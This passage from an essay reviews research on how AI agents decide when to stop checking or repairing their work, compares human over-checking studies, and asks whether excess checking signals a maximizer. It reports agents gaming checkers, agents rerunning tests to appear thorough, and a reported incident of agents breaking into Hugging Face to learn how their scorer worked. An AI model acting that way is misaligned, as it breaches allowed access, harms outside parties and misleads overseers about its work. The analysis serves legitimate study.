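| AMV-Guard | 0 | 1.22 | 73.9 |

AMV-Guard spent a third less than the policy that chose its checks in advance, and neither blocked a safe action. The policy that checked everything still let harmful actions through because it didn't weigh the remaining doubt against the possible loss.

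Like the agent with unreliable tests, the gate stopped checking too soon when it looked only one check ahead. In development runs, a version that valued each check on its own let through only 17 percent of the safe actions, because it often took two checks to justify acting. Looking two checks ahead raised this to 100 percent and increased the average cost of checks from 0.06 to 1.21.

The gate also checked more often when the stakes were higher. When the researchers changed only the size of the loss, it ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 16 percent of the medium ones and 63 percent of the high ones. At high loss, it let through no harmful actions, compared with 64 percent for a version that ignored the loss. But at medium loss, it did no better than that version.

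Results were weaker in AppWorld, a second simulated environment where the researchers used only the core of the system. AMV-Guard cut harmful actions from 19 to 8 percent, but task completion also fell, from 35.5 to 28 percent. Checking everything lowered completion to 11 percent. An owner who cared mostly about finished tasks would have done best without any checks.

### Repairs that do damage

In the patch example, repairing an error always worked. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose checks and repairs can both go wrong. A model writes a solution, and a checker votes eight times on whether to accept it. The agent then either submits the solution or rewrites it and takes another eight votes. The paper's rule, VRR-Stop, determines whether another repair is worthwhile, but doesn't set the number of votes.

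Let b be the probability that the current solution is right, α the probability that a rewrite fixes a wrong solution, and β the probability that a rewrite spoils a right one. Another repair changes the probability of a right solution by

gain = (1 − b) × α − b × β

The agent repairs if the gain is positive, which means that b is below α/(α + β), and otherwise submits.

The rule estimates b by starting with the share of first attempts that are correct and updating it with each vote. A vote to accept multiplies the odds that the solution is correct by the ratio of the checker's acceptance rate for correct solutions to its acceptance rate for incorrect ones. A vote to reject multiplies the odds by the same ratio of rejection rates.

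The same vote count can justify opposite decisions, depending on how often rewrites fix or spoil solutions. In one setting with grade-school mathematics problems, rewrites fixed 42 percent of wrong solutions and spoiled 2 percent of right ones, so the agent should repair until b reaches 0.95. In another, the researchers sabotaged the repairs by changing details in the repairer's copy of the problem. Rewrites then fixed 32 percent of wrong solutions and spoiled 79 percent of right ones, which lowers the threshold to 0.29. With the error rates Wu and colleagues measured, six votes out of eight for a first attempt put b at 0.92 in the first setting and 0.96 in the second, so the agent should rewrite the solution in the first and submit it in the second.

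An agent that keeps repairing its work until its checker accepts it can make the work worse even as its pass rate rises. A higher pass rate would mean more correct solutions if the checker's error rates stayed fixed and it accepted correct solutions more often than wrong ones, but rewriting can change those error rates by making wrong solutions more convincing. Suppose 70 percent of solutions are correct, and the checker accepts 80 percent of correct solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones. The pass rate is then 65 percent. If repairs reduce the share of correct solutions to 50 percent but the checker now accepts 80 percent of wrong ones too, the pass rate rises to 80 percent.

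One sabotaged problem involved a charge for every 10 minutes. The model's correct answer of $75 got four votes out of eight. The repairer's copy had 17 minutes instead of 10, so the repairer changed the answer to $40, which got six votes. In 55 percent of 500 such problems, a rewrite at some point made a correct solution wrong, and 24 percent of these damaging rewrites won a majority of the votes.

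In the sabotaged setting, VRR-Stop reached 72.2 percent accuracy. The paper's main result is that this was 60.6 points higher than five compulsory repairs, but those are a poor comparison because they lowered accuracy from 70 to 11.6 percent. VRR-Stop was only 2.2 points more accurate than submitting the first attempt, which could be chance. Without sabotage, five compulsory repairs reached 87.5 percent, VRR-Stop 84.5 and first attempts 74. VRR-Stop's merit is that its accuracy was close to that of the better simple policy in both settings.

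### Choosing where to look

A long coding task can involve dozens of steps, and checking each of them is expensive. *SWE-VERIFIER* deals with a broader kind of check, in which an agent generates several possible next actions and compares them before it runs one. In a preliminary study, the coding model MiniMax-M2.7 attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with different schedules of comparison:

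| When the agent compared actions | Share of steps (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Cost relative to no comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 75.5 | 1 |
| At every step | 100 | 76.0 | 2.32 |
| At every fifth step | 21 | 75.0 | 1.39 |
| When finishing a task | 4 | 76.6 | 1.29 |

The differences in tasks solved are too small to rank the schedules. The gap between 76.6 and 76.0 percent is three tasks, and each schedule with comparisons had only one run. The difference in cost is more informative, although the 1.29 figure excludes the cost of the model that identified the finishing steps. Comparing actions at every step more than doubled the cost without a clear benefit.

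Ideally, the agent would compare actions only when the gain justified it. The gain is the increase in the probability of solving the task when the agent chooses the best of several actions instead of the one it would otherwise have taken. Nobody can observe that probability during a run, so *SWE-VERIFIER* instead uses a small trained model to score the proposed action from 0 to 1. If the score is below a set threshold, the agent generates alternatives and takes the one with the highest score.

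This is closer to satisficing than to the value of information. A low score suggests that the action is poor, but not that the agent can think of a better one. The threshold also doesn't depend on how much the owner would gain from a solved task.

The best version of the trained system raised the share of tasks solved from 75.5 to 77.2 percent at 1.09 times the cost. It compared actions at 3.4 percent of steps. If the small model costs nothing to run, each additional solved task costs about as much as five ordinary runs. The gain was also 1.7 points with another coding model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Results varied by about a point between runs, so the similar gain on a second model makes the improvement more credible.

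Training mostly reduced the number of unnecessary comparisons. Without special training, the small model solved 76.9 percent of the tasks and compared actions at 12.6 percent of steps. One trained version solved the same share but compared actions at 0.45 percent of steps. That version did worse when it had to compare actions more often. On a subset of 202 tasks, it solved 72.3 percent when it compared actions at about 0.5 percent of steps, 68.5 percent when it made no comparisons, and 67.2 percent when it compared actions at every step.

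### Teaching a model to recognize when it knows enough

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when to stop. In their medical experiment, one model questions a simulated patient, a second decides after each answer whether to stop the questioning, and a third gives a diagnosis. Before training, the second model (3 billion parameters) rarely chose to stop in the conversations the researchers examined, however much the patient had revealed.

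Ordinary training on examples labelled "stop" or "continue" made the model more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. Long conversations usually contain more information, so length predicts the right decision fairly well, but it isn't the reason the decision is right.

To remove this shortcut, Liu and colleagues built pairs of conversations that differ only in the last question and answer. In one, the last answer raises the diagnosing model's success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and the right decision is to stop. In the other, a less useful question leaves the success rate below 30 percent, and the right decision is to continue. Both conversations have the same number of questions, so the model has to use the content to decide. The researchers also added a written explanation of each decision. After this training, the model's tendency to stop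 rose sharply when the decisive answer arrived.

On 102 test conversations, half of them with the decisive answer removed, the untrained model made the right decision 57 percent of the time. Training on the pairs raised this to 85 percent, but adding the explanations lowered it to 66 percent. The explanations helped on the study's other measures, so it isn't clear which version is better at deciding when to stop.

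The skill partly carried over to skin diseases, which the training data had not specifically targeted. The fully trained model still did better than a policy of asking a fixed number of questions, though by a smaller margin. The untrained model and the one with ordinary training did worse than that policy. Additional reinforcement learning tended to make conversations longer. Its reward was +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, with no deduction for each question.

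A second experiment, closer to the problem of rechecking, used a small model to decide when the reasoning on a competition mathematics problem had gone far enough. The answers became more accurate and used fewer tokens. In both experiments, however, the stopping point depends only on success rates, so the trained model cannot ask more questions when a misdiagnosis would be fatal than when it would be harmless.

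### What the rules need to know

The five systems get the numbers for their rules from different places:

| System | What it estimates | When it stops | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Value of the next one or two checks | No check is worth its cost | Labelled cases, stated reliability of checks, losses fitted to data or set by hand |
| Wu and colleagues | Gain from another repair | The gain is not positive | Repeated votes and up to 300 labelled repairs |
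| *SWE-VERIFIER* | Quality of the proposed action | The score reaches a threshold | About 30,000 labels from a stronger model |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether there is enough information | The trained model judges that there is | Measured success rates |
| Dong and colleagues | Value of the next question | No question is worth its price | The model's own probabilities, stated rewards and prices |

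An unaided agent may never find out which of its past patches failed or how often its tests miss an error, and users who ask for a program to be fixed rarely say how much harm a faulty fix would do. Even the penalties in these systems can be guesses. Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question to the user, though a tenth interruption may well be more annoying than the first.

The probabilities also have to be calibrated, which means that events given a probability of 90 percent happen about 90 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues tested the same stopping rule with the raw confidence attached to each memory instead of their calibrated estimates. The raw confidence was so high that no check seemed worthwhile, so the gate never ran one. It let through harmful actions in 65.8 percent of cases, almost as many as with no gate. Calibrating with a tenth of the training data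 reduced the harmful cases to 3.4 percent, but the gate then blocked 14 percent of safe actions. With half the data, it made neither kind of mistake.

Bad estimates can also make an agent ask too many questions. Dong and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in guessing games and varied the penalty for each question. At a penalty of 0.05, the value-of-information rule scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, less than the best alternative's 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas asking nothing would have scored 0. If an agent's probabilities are accurate, having the option to ask shouldn't lower its expected score. Unless the result was chance, the model probably overestimated how informative the answers would be. The researchers found its probabilities less reliable for medical diagnosis, the game with the higher stakes.

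The worst failure came from a checker, Llama-3-8B, that could barely tell right from wrong. It accepted 39 percent of correct solutions and 36 percent of wrong ones. Wu and colleagues estimated these rates from the pattern of votes, without labels, and concluded that the checker rejected only 8 percent of correct solutions, when it actually rejected 61 percent. The estimate from 120 examples had been 27 percent, so more data made it worse. Because VRR-Stop relied on the low estimate, it counted rejections as strong evidence of an error and kept triggering repairs, which broke 94 percent of the correct solutions they were applied to. Accuracy was 80.3 percent without repairs and 22.3 percent with VRR-Stop.

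A large error in an estimate can also be harmless if it doesn't change the decision. For a checker based on Mistral-7B, the estimated rate of accepting wrong solutions was off by 66 points, but the rule did almost as well as it would have with the true rates.

For checkers as poor as Llama, the researchers propose a cruder rule, under which the agent keeps its current solution unless a rewrite gets at least five more votes out of eight. The rule brought accuracy back to 79.3 percent without any estimate of the checker's error rates. But someone must first notice that the checker is unreliable, and the test for that uses labelled examples.

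### What a correction reveals about the cause

The calibration experiment shows that estimates alone can determine how much a system checks. AMV-Guard went from no checks to about one per case when its probabilities changed but its rule and losses stayed the same. However, its designers built it to apply that rule, so the result doesn't show that a language model deciding for itself when to check does so too much or too little because of a similar miscalculation.

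Adding a gate to an agent provides even less evidence about the agent itself. A program that blocks useless tests will reduce the number that run, even if the model proposes just as many as before. This will happen whether the model proposes them out of habit, because it overestimates their chance of finding something, or to be certain.

Training gives somewhat better evidence. Liu and colleagues used fewer than 5,000 examples to make a small model's stopping decisions depend on what it had learned, so its earlier reluctance to stop was not a fixed limit for such a model. But the training may have improved the model's estimates or just replaced one habit with another, and its success doesn't show which.

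A more direct test would give the unchanged model accurate figures for its error rate, the sensitivity of its tests and the owner's losses. If its checking then moved to the task owner's benchmark, it had probably been misjudging those figures. Better estimates would not be enough to stop the excess checking if the model kept running tests that it had classified as unable to reveal anything new.

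## Whether excess checking shows that an agent is a maximizer

By definition, a maximizer never checks more than its own goals and beliefs justify. If an agent runs ten tests on a patch when its owner would have wanted two, and the agent's own goals and beliefs don't justify ten either, then running them is evidence that it is not a maximizer. Someone who accepts the paperclip argument might instead take the extra tests as a sign that the agent is a maximizer, like the machine that never finishes counting.

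The paperclip argument predicts that an agent will check beyond the task owner's benchmark if its goal leaves out costs that the owner bears. That prediction depends on both what the agent's goal contains and how the agent chooses, which can vary independently. A maximizer whose goal included those costs would stop after two tests, while a satisficer that stopped only when the probability of an error was below one in a million would run eight, whatever they cost.

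Ten tests are therefore evidence of a maximizer only if a maximizer is more likely to run them than other agents are. Bostrom argues that a very intelligent agent would predictably want such things as resources but might pursue them in ways that wouldn't readily occur to us, so he doesn't claim to know exactly what a maximizer would do. A more specific explanation, such as a trained habit of rerunning tests, may better fit a log full of repeated tests.

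### Four explanations and what they predict

An agent might exceed the owner's benchmark for checking because its goal omits a cost, such as the owner's computing bill. The paperclip argument depends on this explanation.

An agent might check too much because it made a wrong estimate, not because it is a maximizer. Even if it accounts for all the time and resources that checking takes, it will check too much if it overestimates the probability of an error, the chance that the next check will reveal one, or the loss from an undetected error.

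An agent may also recheck out of habit. If rechecking was rewarded in training or appeared in the solutions the agent learned from, it may recheck in similar situations without considering whether another check is worthwhile. Or it may be following an instruction to be certain.

Each explanation implies a different response when circumstances change. The predictions in this table are an original inference from the standard theory, not the results of an experiment:

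| Change | Omitted cost | Wrong estimate | Trained habit | Instruction to be certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each check gets a price that the agent cares about, equal to the owner's cost | Checking falls to the owner's benchmark | Checking stays too high | Little change | Little change if the agent puts the instruction first |
| The agent learns how often its work and its tests fail | Little change | Checking falls to the owner's benchmark | Little change | Little change |
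| The stakes rise | Slow rise, or none if checks cost the agent nothing | Slow rise | Little change | Little change |
| The only check left is a repeat of a deterministic test that has passed | No reason to run it | Runs it only if it thinks the result could differ | May run it | May run it |
| More resources become available | Uses them for new checks and may seek more | Uses them only if it had run short | Little change | Uses them if the instruction seems to require it |

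An agent that ignores the time and other resources checking takes will check about as much whatever its true error rate, because any remaining doubt seems to it to justify another check. The same is true of an agent following an instruction to be certain, because any error rate above zero leaves some uncertainty.

Habits are the hardest explanation to rule out. Training can teach an agent to check more when a request mentions high stakes, or less when it mentions a tight budget. An agent with such a habit would respond like one that weighs the benefits of checking against its drawbacks. The two should respond differently in unfamiliar situations, for example when checking has a kind of drawback that the agent never encountered in training.

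Wrong estimates are less likely than they may seem to cause long runs of independent checks, because clean results correct them. Suppose the patch tests have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a cost of 1, and one patch in ten is faulty. If every test passes, an agent with the correct estimate runs two, one that believes half its patches are faulty runs three, and one that believes 99 in 100 are faulty runs six. To run ten, an agent would have to start out more than 99.996 percent sure of an error.

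Other mistakes would have to be just as extreme. If the agent has the right error rate, no false belief about the tests' sensitivity can by itself lead it to run more than four. To run ten, it would have to overestimate the savings from catching an error by a factor of more than 240,000. Few agents are likely to make a mistake that large, but a designer can simply forget to include a cost in the agent's goal.

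Two kinds of false belief lead to long runs of checks. An agent may fail to lower its estimate of the chance of a bug after a clean test, or it may wrongly suspect that the patch has changed since the last test.

### What a repeated test suggests

Rerunning a deterministic test that has passed, on code that nobody has changed, doesn't serve any goal about the result. If the rerun used no resources, a maximizer would be indifferent to it, so its goal wouldn't explain why it ran the test again. The rerun therefore suggests a habit or an instruction. The agent that reran a passing test suite six times had been instructed to be unusually certain, in the request from Weinberger and Hozez.

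A search for new independent checks is better explained by a goal that omits the owner's costs. Writing a fresh test from the specification, asking for a human reviewer or trying to get more computing time can still reduce the agent's doubt. If the agent keeps doing these things long after the owner would have stopped, and nobody has told it to, its goal may well omit those costs.

Suppose that the agent had no instruction to be certain and that you consider the other three explanations equally likely. Suppose also that you expect a worthless rerun from 2 percent of agents that omit a cost, 10 percent of those with a wrong estimate and 40 percent of those with a habit. After you see a single worthless rerun, the probability of an omitted cost falls from 33 to 4 percent and that of a habit rises from 33 to 77 percent. The inputs are guesses, but a worthless rerun makes habit more likely relative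 to an omitted cost whenever such reruns are rarer among agents that omit a cost than among those with a habit.

This reasoning holds only if the agent's goal concerns the patch itself. If training rewarded work that looked thorough to a reviewer, another passing run in the log could raise the expected reward while revealing nothing about the code. An agent that reran tests for this reason could still be a maximizer. One could test for this by varying whether anybody reads the log and seeing whether the amount of checking changes.

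The cause of excess checking can also lie outside the model. Weinberger and Hozez ran Sonnet 5 on five tasks in DeepSeek Harness, which by default requested aggressive reasoning every time it called the model. When a program adjusted this effort setting, the average cost of a run fell from 28 cents to 7, and all 15 runs succeeded with or without the adjustment. In Claude Code, the same adjustment saved only about 19 percent. These costs cover all of the model's work, not only its checks. Much of the cost in DeepSeek Harness came from a default setting, but someone who saw only the bill might have attributed it to the model's own tendency to check too much.

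Bostrom warns against reading human motives into machines, and gives the example of saying that a car "really didn't want to start". Humans sometimes check because they are anxious to be right, and experiments can measure how far their checking exceeds a benchmark.

### People who look for too long

In 1966, Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards published an experiment in which one of two lights came on in each of 1,000 trials. One light was more frequent, with a probability of 0.6 or 0.7. On every trial, a participant could either watch which light came on or bet on one of them without seeing the result. A right bet won 5 cents and a wrong one lost 5 cents. Participants could learn which light was more frequent only by watching. Betting on a light with a probability of 0.7 wins 2 cents on average, so someone who had already identified it gave up an average of 2 cents each time they watched instead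 of betting.

The best plan is to watch only at the start and then bet on the more frequent light every time. Rakow, Newell and Zougkou (2010) report in *The role of working memory in information acquisition and decision making* that participants watched about ten times as often as was optimal.

They did this even though every look used up a chance to win money. If they wanted money, they looked far more often than their own benchmark called for, which a maximizer would not do. They also failed to maximize in other ways. They spread their looks over the whole experiment, so they placed early bets without information that they later gave up other bets to get. Many also divided their bets between the lights in roughly the proportions they had seen. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, this wins 58 percent of bets, compared with 70 percent for always betting on the more likely light, and lowers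 the average winnings per bet from 2 cents to 0.8.

Rakow and colleagues ran two similar experiments and found that participants who adopted the best betting strategy, always betting on the better light, also gathered information more efficiently. If excess checking were a mark of maximizers, we would expect these participants to have been less efficient. But this strategy is only one way to maximize, and it doesn't require much calculation.

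A wrong estimate may explain some of the extra looking. In *Information versus reward in a changing world*, Navarro and Newell (2014) had 108 people play five games of 50 trials each, in which one light came on about 70 percent of the time. For one group, the better light stayed the same throughout each game. The researchers warned the other group that the better light might occasionally change, and it changed four times in 250 trials.

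If you think the lights may change, you become less confident with every trial you don't look, so it makes sense to check again from time to time. Navarro and Newell fitted a model of this kind to each participant's choices. People whose lights never changed behaved as if there were a 3.5 percent chance of a change on every trial. At that rate, there is about an even chance that something has changed after 20 trials without a look. People with changing lights behaved as if the chance were 7.5 percent, when it was 1.6 percent. The model fits the choices closely, but the researchers point out that this is only moderately strong evidence, because the model uses ten adjustable numbers to fit 25 data points per person.

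They also suggest that overestimating the rate of change may be sensible caution. In simulated games with unchanging lights, a player who expected changes scored 21 points and one who expected none scored 29. With changing lights, the player who expected changes scored 15 and the one who expected none lost 11. These scores imply that a player should keep checking if they see more than about a 24 percent chance that the lights can change. Each score comes from a single game, so the exact percentage means little, but wrongly expecting no changes lost about three times as many points as wrongly expecting them. The participants' extra looks may therefore have been reasonable given what they believed about the lights, even if they were excessive by the experimenters' benchmark. A coding agent would likewise have a reason to rerun a passing test if it suspected that another program had edited its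 files.

People don't always look for too long. In an earlier paper for *Predecisional Processes in Decision Making* (Hunt and Zink, 1964), Edwards reported an experiment in which real decision makers came fairly close to ideal ones. In the four studies of *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions*, people considered options in sequence and usually stopped sooner than an ideal observer would have.

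In most versions of that task, participants aimed to get one of the three best options. When the reward instead depended on the value of the chosen option, and there were no more than 12 options, they no longer consistently stopped too soon. Participants considered about the same number of options under both payoffs, but the ideal observer considers fewer when the reward depends on value. Someone who checks about the same amount whatever the payoff can therefore look careless in one task and about right in another, and one would expect a habit to be insensitive to the payoff in this way.

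People sometimes even seek information that cannot affect their decision. *Paying For Confidence* offers explanations for this other than a desire for certainty. In one experiment, students could go on holiday whether they had passed an exam or failed it. A student might still have mistakenly thought the result would affect the choice, because the holiday would be a reward in one case and a consolation in the other. In other experiments, people may not have revised their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and so may not have realized the information was useless. In each case, people would have misjudged what the information was worth.

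### Information gathering in obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts or feel driven to repeat actions, such as checking that the windows are closed. Hauser, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017), in *Increased decision thresholds enhance information gathering performance in juvenile Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)*, compared 16 adolescents who had OCD with 16 others of similar age and intelligence.

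In each game, a participant saw 25 covered cards and had to decide whether most of them were yellow or blue, after uncovering as many as he or she wished. In ten games, uncovering cards was free. A right answer won 100 points and a wrong one lost 100. In another ten, a right answer won 250 points minus 10 for each uncovered card, and a wrong one still lost 100. The averages were:

| | Adolescents with OCD | Comparison group |
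|---|---|---|
| Cards uncovered when this was free | 18.1 | 12.9 |
| Cards uncovered when each lowered the prize | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Total points won | 1,929 | 1,406 |

The patients uncovered more cards and won more points, though the difference of two cards in the games that penalized uncovering cards could be due to chance. A player can be certain only after seeing 13 cards of one colour. The comparison group uncovered 12.9 cards on average in the games without a penalty, so its members must often have stopped while still in doubt. Stopping early didn't save them time, because the program adjusted the wait between games. Judged by points, the patients were probably closer to the best policy in these games, and their checking was excessive only compared with that of other adolescents.

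Both groups uncovered about half as many cards when each card they uncovered lowered the prize. A habit that ignored costs wouldn't have produced this drop. In the researchers' model, people stop partly because continuing has a subjective cost, such as impatience, that starts small and then climbs. In the games where uncovering cards was free, this cost began to climb steeply after about 22 cards in the patients and 16 in the comparison group.

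This resembles an omitted cost, since the patients gave less weight to something that made the others stop. But Hauser and colleagues note that these costs are meaningful only relative to the possible outcomes. An agent that cares little about effort can therefore uncover the same cards as one that cares a great deal about being right, and a record of when they stopped won't distinguish them.

In *Increased decision thresholds trigger extended information gathering across the compulsivity spectrum*, Hauser, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in adults with no psychiatric diagnosis. From a sample of 2,409 young people, they chose 20 who scored high on a questionnaire about obsessive and compulsive symptoms and 20 who scored low, and matched the groups for depression and anxiety. In games without a penalty for uncovering cards, the high scorers uncovered about five more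 cards than the low scorers and won more points. In games with a points penalty, they uncovered only about one more, a difference that could be due to chance, and both groups uncovered more cards than an optimal player would.

Whether the high scorers checked too much in the free games depends on what they were trying to achieve. If they wanted the most points, the extra cards were worthwhile. If they wanted the most points per minute, the extra cards made no difference, because both groups earned points at about the same rate. The participants' pay didn't depend on their points, so anyone who wanted only to be paid and finish quickly should have uncovered the one card the rules required in each game and then guessed.

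The results give no reason to regard the patients or the high scorers as maximizers in general. The adults in both groups seem to have uncovered too many cards because they misjudged what they lost by uncovering each one. Uncovering cards is also a limited guide to compulsive checking. Among the patients, it was related to how indecisive they said they were (a correlation of 0.58), but not clearly to the severity of their symptoms (0.16). The groups were small, nine of the 16 patients were taking medication, and an earlier study using the same task found no significant difference between adults with OCD and other people.

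Other researchers attribute compulsive behaviour to excessive reliance on habit. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some people with OCD may be mainly indecisive and others mainly prone to habits, or that people who can't reach a decision by deliberating may fall back on habits. If researchers can't yet separate these explanations in people, whom they can interview, they are unlikely to separate them in an AI agent by reading its log.

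### Agents that investigated their scorer

In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking abilities. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

This is suggestive because the agents sought new information from outside the resources they had been given. An omitted cost would explain that better than it would explain rerunning a passing test. An agent whose goal is a high score could find it very valuable to know how the scorer works, and might not count harm to an outside company as a cost.

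But finding out how a scorer works is different from checking finished work, and it can be part of finding out what the task is. Training that rewards high scores might also give agents a habit of investigating scorers, which they would follow without considering whether it was worthwhile. And a single incident has no comparison group, so we can't learn from it what the same agents would have done if the information had been less useful, or if getting it had used up something they needed.

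### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could make such comparisons for ordinary checking by separately varying the resources each check uses, the error rate and the sensitivity of the checks. They would give an agent many finished patches, some with planted errors, and let it run as many tests as it liked before handing over each patch. Each test would use a fresh random selection of inputs, so that it revealed a planted error with a fixed probability, independently of earlier tests.

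Testing must have a drawback that matters to the agent, and telling the agent that tests cost its owner money might not be enough. In the experiment with the lights, each look used up a chance to bet. Researchers could do something similar by giving the agent a fixed number of steps for a whole batch of patches, so that each test uses steps it could otherwise spend on getting another patch right. They could increase the drawback by making each test use more steps.

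Suppose that catching an error saves 90, as in the patch example. A maximizer that knew all the figures would run the following numbers of tests if they all passed:

| Probability of an error | Sensitivity of each test | Price of 0.1 | Price of 1 | Price of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
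| 0.4 | 0.2 | 22 | 11 | 0 |

Researchers would learn more from the weak tests. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the best number of tests never exceeds four, so an agent that ignored the figures and always ran two would never be far wrong. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the best number ranges from 0 to 22, so no fixed number is always close to it.

If the agent ran as many tests as it could when they used no steps, but followed the table once they had a price, the best explanation would be an omitted cost. A wrong estimate would consistently shift the number of tests away from the table. For example, an agent that thought one patch in ten was faulty, when the true figure was one in a hundred, would run 14 weak tests instead of 3 at a price of 0.1, and should drop to 3 once it learned the true rate. If the agent ran about the same number of tests in all 18 conditions, it would probably be following a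 habit. To detect the effect of an instruction, the researchers would send each request both with and without a demand for certainty.

An agent may not believe its error rate just because it is told the figure. Navarro and Newell remark that people can't be sure of a rate of change they are told, because experimenters lie. In their first game, among people who saw identical sequences of lights, a warning that the lights might change had no effect on how often they looked. By the third and fifth games, people who had experienced changes timed their looks differently from those who hadn't, even when the sequences were identical. The agent should therefore also see the results of many earlier patches.

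For some patches, the researchers should let the agent run only one check, a repeat of a deterministic test that has already passed. In separate runs, they could ask the agent whether the repeat could reveal anything new. If it usually said no but still ran the repeat in the runs where they didn't ask, a habit would be a more likely explanation than a wrong estimate. For other patches, they could let the agent request more steps or a reviewer who hadn't seen the earlier tests. An agent that ignored the resources these requests use would keep making them even after learning that errors were rare.

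More than one explanation may apply to the same agent. Suppose an agent runs 30 weak tests on each patch when the best number is 3. If stating a price reduces this to 14, and stating both the price and the true error rate reduces it to 3, the agent had both left out a cost and misjudged its errors. Fifty runs in each of the 18 conditions would total 900 runs per model, about a fifth of the number Weinberger and Hozez collected. Including the versions with a demand for certainty would raise the total to 1,800.

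Finding an omitted cost still wouldn't establish that the agent was a maximizer. A satisficer with a demanding standard might also run many free tests, but it would run just as many when each test had a price, as long as its budget lasted. The strongest evidence of maximizing would be that the agent's number of tests closely matched the table in every condition, including those where the best number is zero, and on kinds of task not seen in training. The way its checking varied would then show that it was a maximizer, even though it never checked more than was worthwhile.
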